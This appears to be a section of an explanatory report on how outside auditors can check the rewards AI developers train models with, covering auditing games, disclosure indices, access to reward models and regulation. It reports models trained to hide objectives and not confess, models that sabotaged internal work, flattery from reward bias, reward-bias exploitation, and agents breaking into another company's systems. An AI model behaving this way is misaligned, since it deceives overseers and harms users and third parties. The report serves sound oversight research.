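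These results don't show that auditors can do without inside records. AuditBench's tools didn't include a search of the training data, a comparison of training checkpoints or a log of rewards. Some of the best tools also worked by getting the model to reproduce traces of its training data. For example, one model had a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write messages as the user, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then discovered the favouritism. An auditor with the training transcripts could have read about such users directly.

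Deeper access can also bring diminishing returns. When Goyal and colleagues trained networks to detect lies told by four large language models, access to one layer of a model's activations was important, but access to more layers added little. More access sometimes made the detectors worse at catching kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Goyal and colleagues also say that more data or computing power can sometimes make up for limited access, but by "data" they mean queries to the finished model, not the data used to train it. They suggest adding documentation and logs to future experiments, so how useful a reward log is compared with extra queries remains unknown.

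### Planted objectives and accidental ones

A reward model's biases usually reach a policy by accident, so it matters how closely planted objectives resemble accidental ones. Planted objectives are easier to find in some respects. AuditBench notes that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a network's representations, whereas an ordinary policy may acquire a habit through more diffuse changes. The teams investigating Marks's model also knew there was something to find. Auditors who find nothing in a commercial model can't tell whether the model is sound or they have missed something.

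Searching the training data probably works better in these games than it would in practice. Marks's training data contained documents that plainly described the hidden objective, so a search for "reward model" would be a good start. A length bias spread over a whole preference dataset would likely be harder to find this way, because no document describes it.

Models trained on examples of a behaviour are closer to ordinary RLHF policies than models trained on descriptions of it, and they were harder to audit in AuditBench. Averaged over all tools, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on descriptions and given the weaker training against confessing. On models trained on examples and given the stronger version, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

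But part of that difficulty comes from training the models not to confess, which doesn't normally happen with accidental habits. OpenAI didn't teach GPT-5.4 to hide its goblins, and users could see them. Flattery and self-promotion were also easy to find in AuditBench, because the models displayed them in ordinary conversation. In January 2026, Anthropic described a blind test that included three models that sabotaged the company's internal work but hadn't been trained to avoid detection. A human auditor working with an agent identified all three and wrongly flagged neither of the two harmless models.

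So we can't use these games to estimate how often audits detect accidental biases. They are more useful for comparing tools and for showing that finding nothing suspicious in a few hundred prompts is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

### What developers disclose

Most leading developers publish too little for outsiders to check claims about how they rewarded a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36.

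The fall may partly reflect new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Several of the index's indicators would help someone auditing a reward. They cover the instructions a developer gave the people who produced its data, where those people live and how much it paid them. They also cover whether the developer trained on data from its own users and what objective it used at each stage of training. None of the 100 indicators mentions reward models, though. A developer could probably meet the one on training objectives by saying that it optimised the model for human preferences, without disclosing what the reward model had learned to score highly.

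Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks but give limited detail about their methods. Companies often present these evaluations in system cards, which are reports on a new model's properties and risks. A system card could also list the reward signals, their weights and the largest biases the developer found in each signal.

Makers of open reward models have disclosed much more. Wang's team could search a Skywork model for biases because its weights are public, and Christian and colleagues could train new reward models on the Skywork comparisons. These releases have been very useful for understanding reward models in general, but auditors can't use them to learn what reward ChatGPT or Claude was trained with.

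OpenAI published its most detailed accounts of its rewards after things went wrong, when GPT-4o flattered users and later models kept mentioning goblins. These accounts explain more than a benchmark score could, but OpenAI chose which signals and figures to report. An auditor would also want the same information about updates that seemed to go well.

### Whether to open reward models to the public

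In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* (2023), a post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers submit text to a reward model and see its scores. He pointed out that outsiders had never had substantial access to a leading company's reward model, even though it filtered everything users saw. He thought the company would also benefit, because outside tests could help it make its models more robust.

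He was also worried about where the rewards would come from. Companies could infer approval from behaviour, such as whether a user closed the tab while the chatbot was still answering or pressed the button for another answer. A reward model trained on such signals would measure what keeps people using the product, which may not be what they would say they want. GPT-4o's trouble with thumbs-up ratings two years later involved more explicit feedback, but it supports his view that outsiders have reason to ask which signals a company uses.

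Auditors would need access to the policy as well as the reward model, because the reward model would reveal some preferences that never affected users. For example, a policy may never learn a bonus for something it hardly ever writes, such as triple spaces. Lambert therefore overstated his argument when he wrote that reinforcement learning is known to extract all the information in a reward model.

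Companies have commercial reasons to refuse access. Lambert acknowledged that it might help competitors reproduce a company's models, though he thought reward models seemed to carry less of this risk than the language models companies already sold access to. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary query access to copy a model's abilities, extract training data or find ways around its safeguards.

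Earlier experiments give a rough idea of how many scores it would take to copy a reward model. The 100,000 pairs that Gao and colleagues labelled with their gold reward model amount to about 200,000 scores. An auditor who tested 20 suspected biases on 500 pairs each would need 20,000. A limit on queries could therefore allow a serious audit while making a good copy more difficult. It wouldn't prevent copying, because a small reward model can learn something from even 10,000 labelled pairs, and several researchers could pool their results.

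Publishing a grader might also make it easier to game, but the risk differs from that of publishing a credit score formula, which borrowers could study to raise their scores. The grader scores the policy, and training already pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, whether or not the grader is public.

But text about the grader could end up in the policy's training data. In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, the model learned about biases from documents and later exploited some that its reward training had never covered. A detailed public list of a real reward model's faults could conceivably teach a later policy to exploit them too. This is far from certain, because the researchers trained their model on many such documents and then rewarded it for acting on them. When they instead described a new bias in a prompt, their Llama model was only slightly more likely to exploit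 it if the prompt attributed it to a reward model rather than to someone else, and the difference could have been due to chance. A developer could also filter such lists out of its training data.

Private access avoids much of the risk of publication. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors details that would be dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to trust the auditors, so Brundage and colleagues also want them to disclose their financial ties and publish at least a summary of their findings. The auditors' test questions should be kept secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass them.

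### What developers must do, have promised and have done

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, what a model is "designed to optimise for". A developer might meet this requirement by writing only that the model optimises for human preferences as predicted by a reward model. An auditor would learn far more if the answer also covered the data behind those predictions, the weight of each reward signal and the known biases. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the EU's code of practice for such models involves private disclosure to regulators and to companies that build on the models, so a developer can comply without telling the public anything.

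California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A reward that made a chatbot flatter its users would normally fall outside that definition, so an auditor investigating the flattery would have to get the reward logs another way.

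Companies have also voluntarily promised more access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see much more than an outsider with query access. But Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators and a larger body of auditors who see less but are more independent. Embedded evaluators may also be unable to score answers with the reward model, read the training logs or compare checkpoints unless their agreement includes that access.

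External investigators' access can be limited even after a serious incident. In a recent case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

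Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how much confidence an audit deserves. They consider the first the best of current practice and want the leading companies to soon reach the second, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what a company tells them. They say that an auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but that the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

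An auditor could already check many claims about a reward without those methods. To test whether a reward model favours flattery, for example, they need the model's scores for a few hundred pairs of answers and enough logs to confirm that the developer used that model in training. The developer has both during training, but an auditor can see them only if the developer keeps them and agrees to hand them over.
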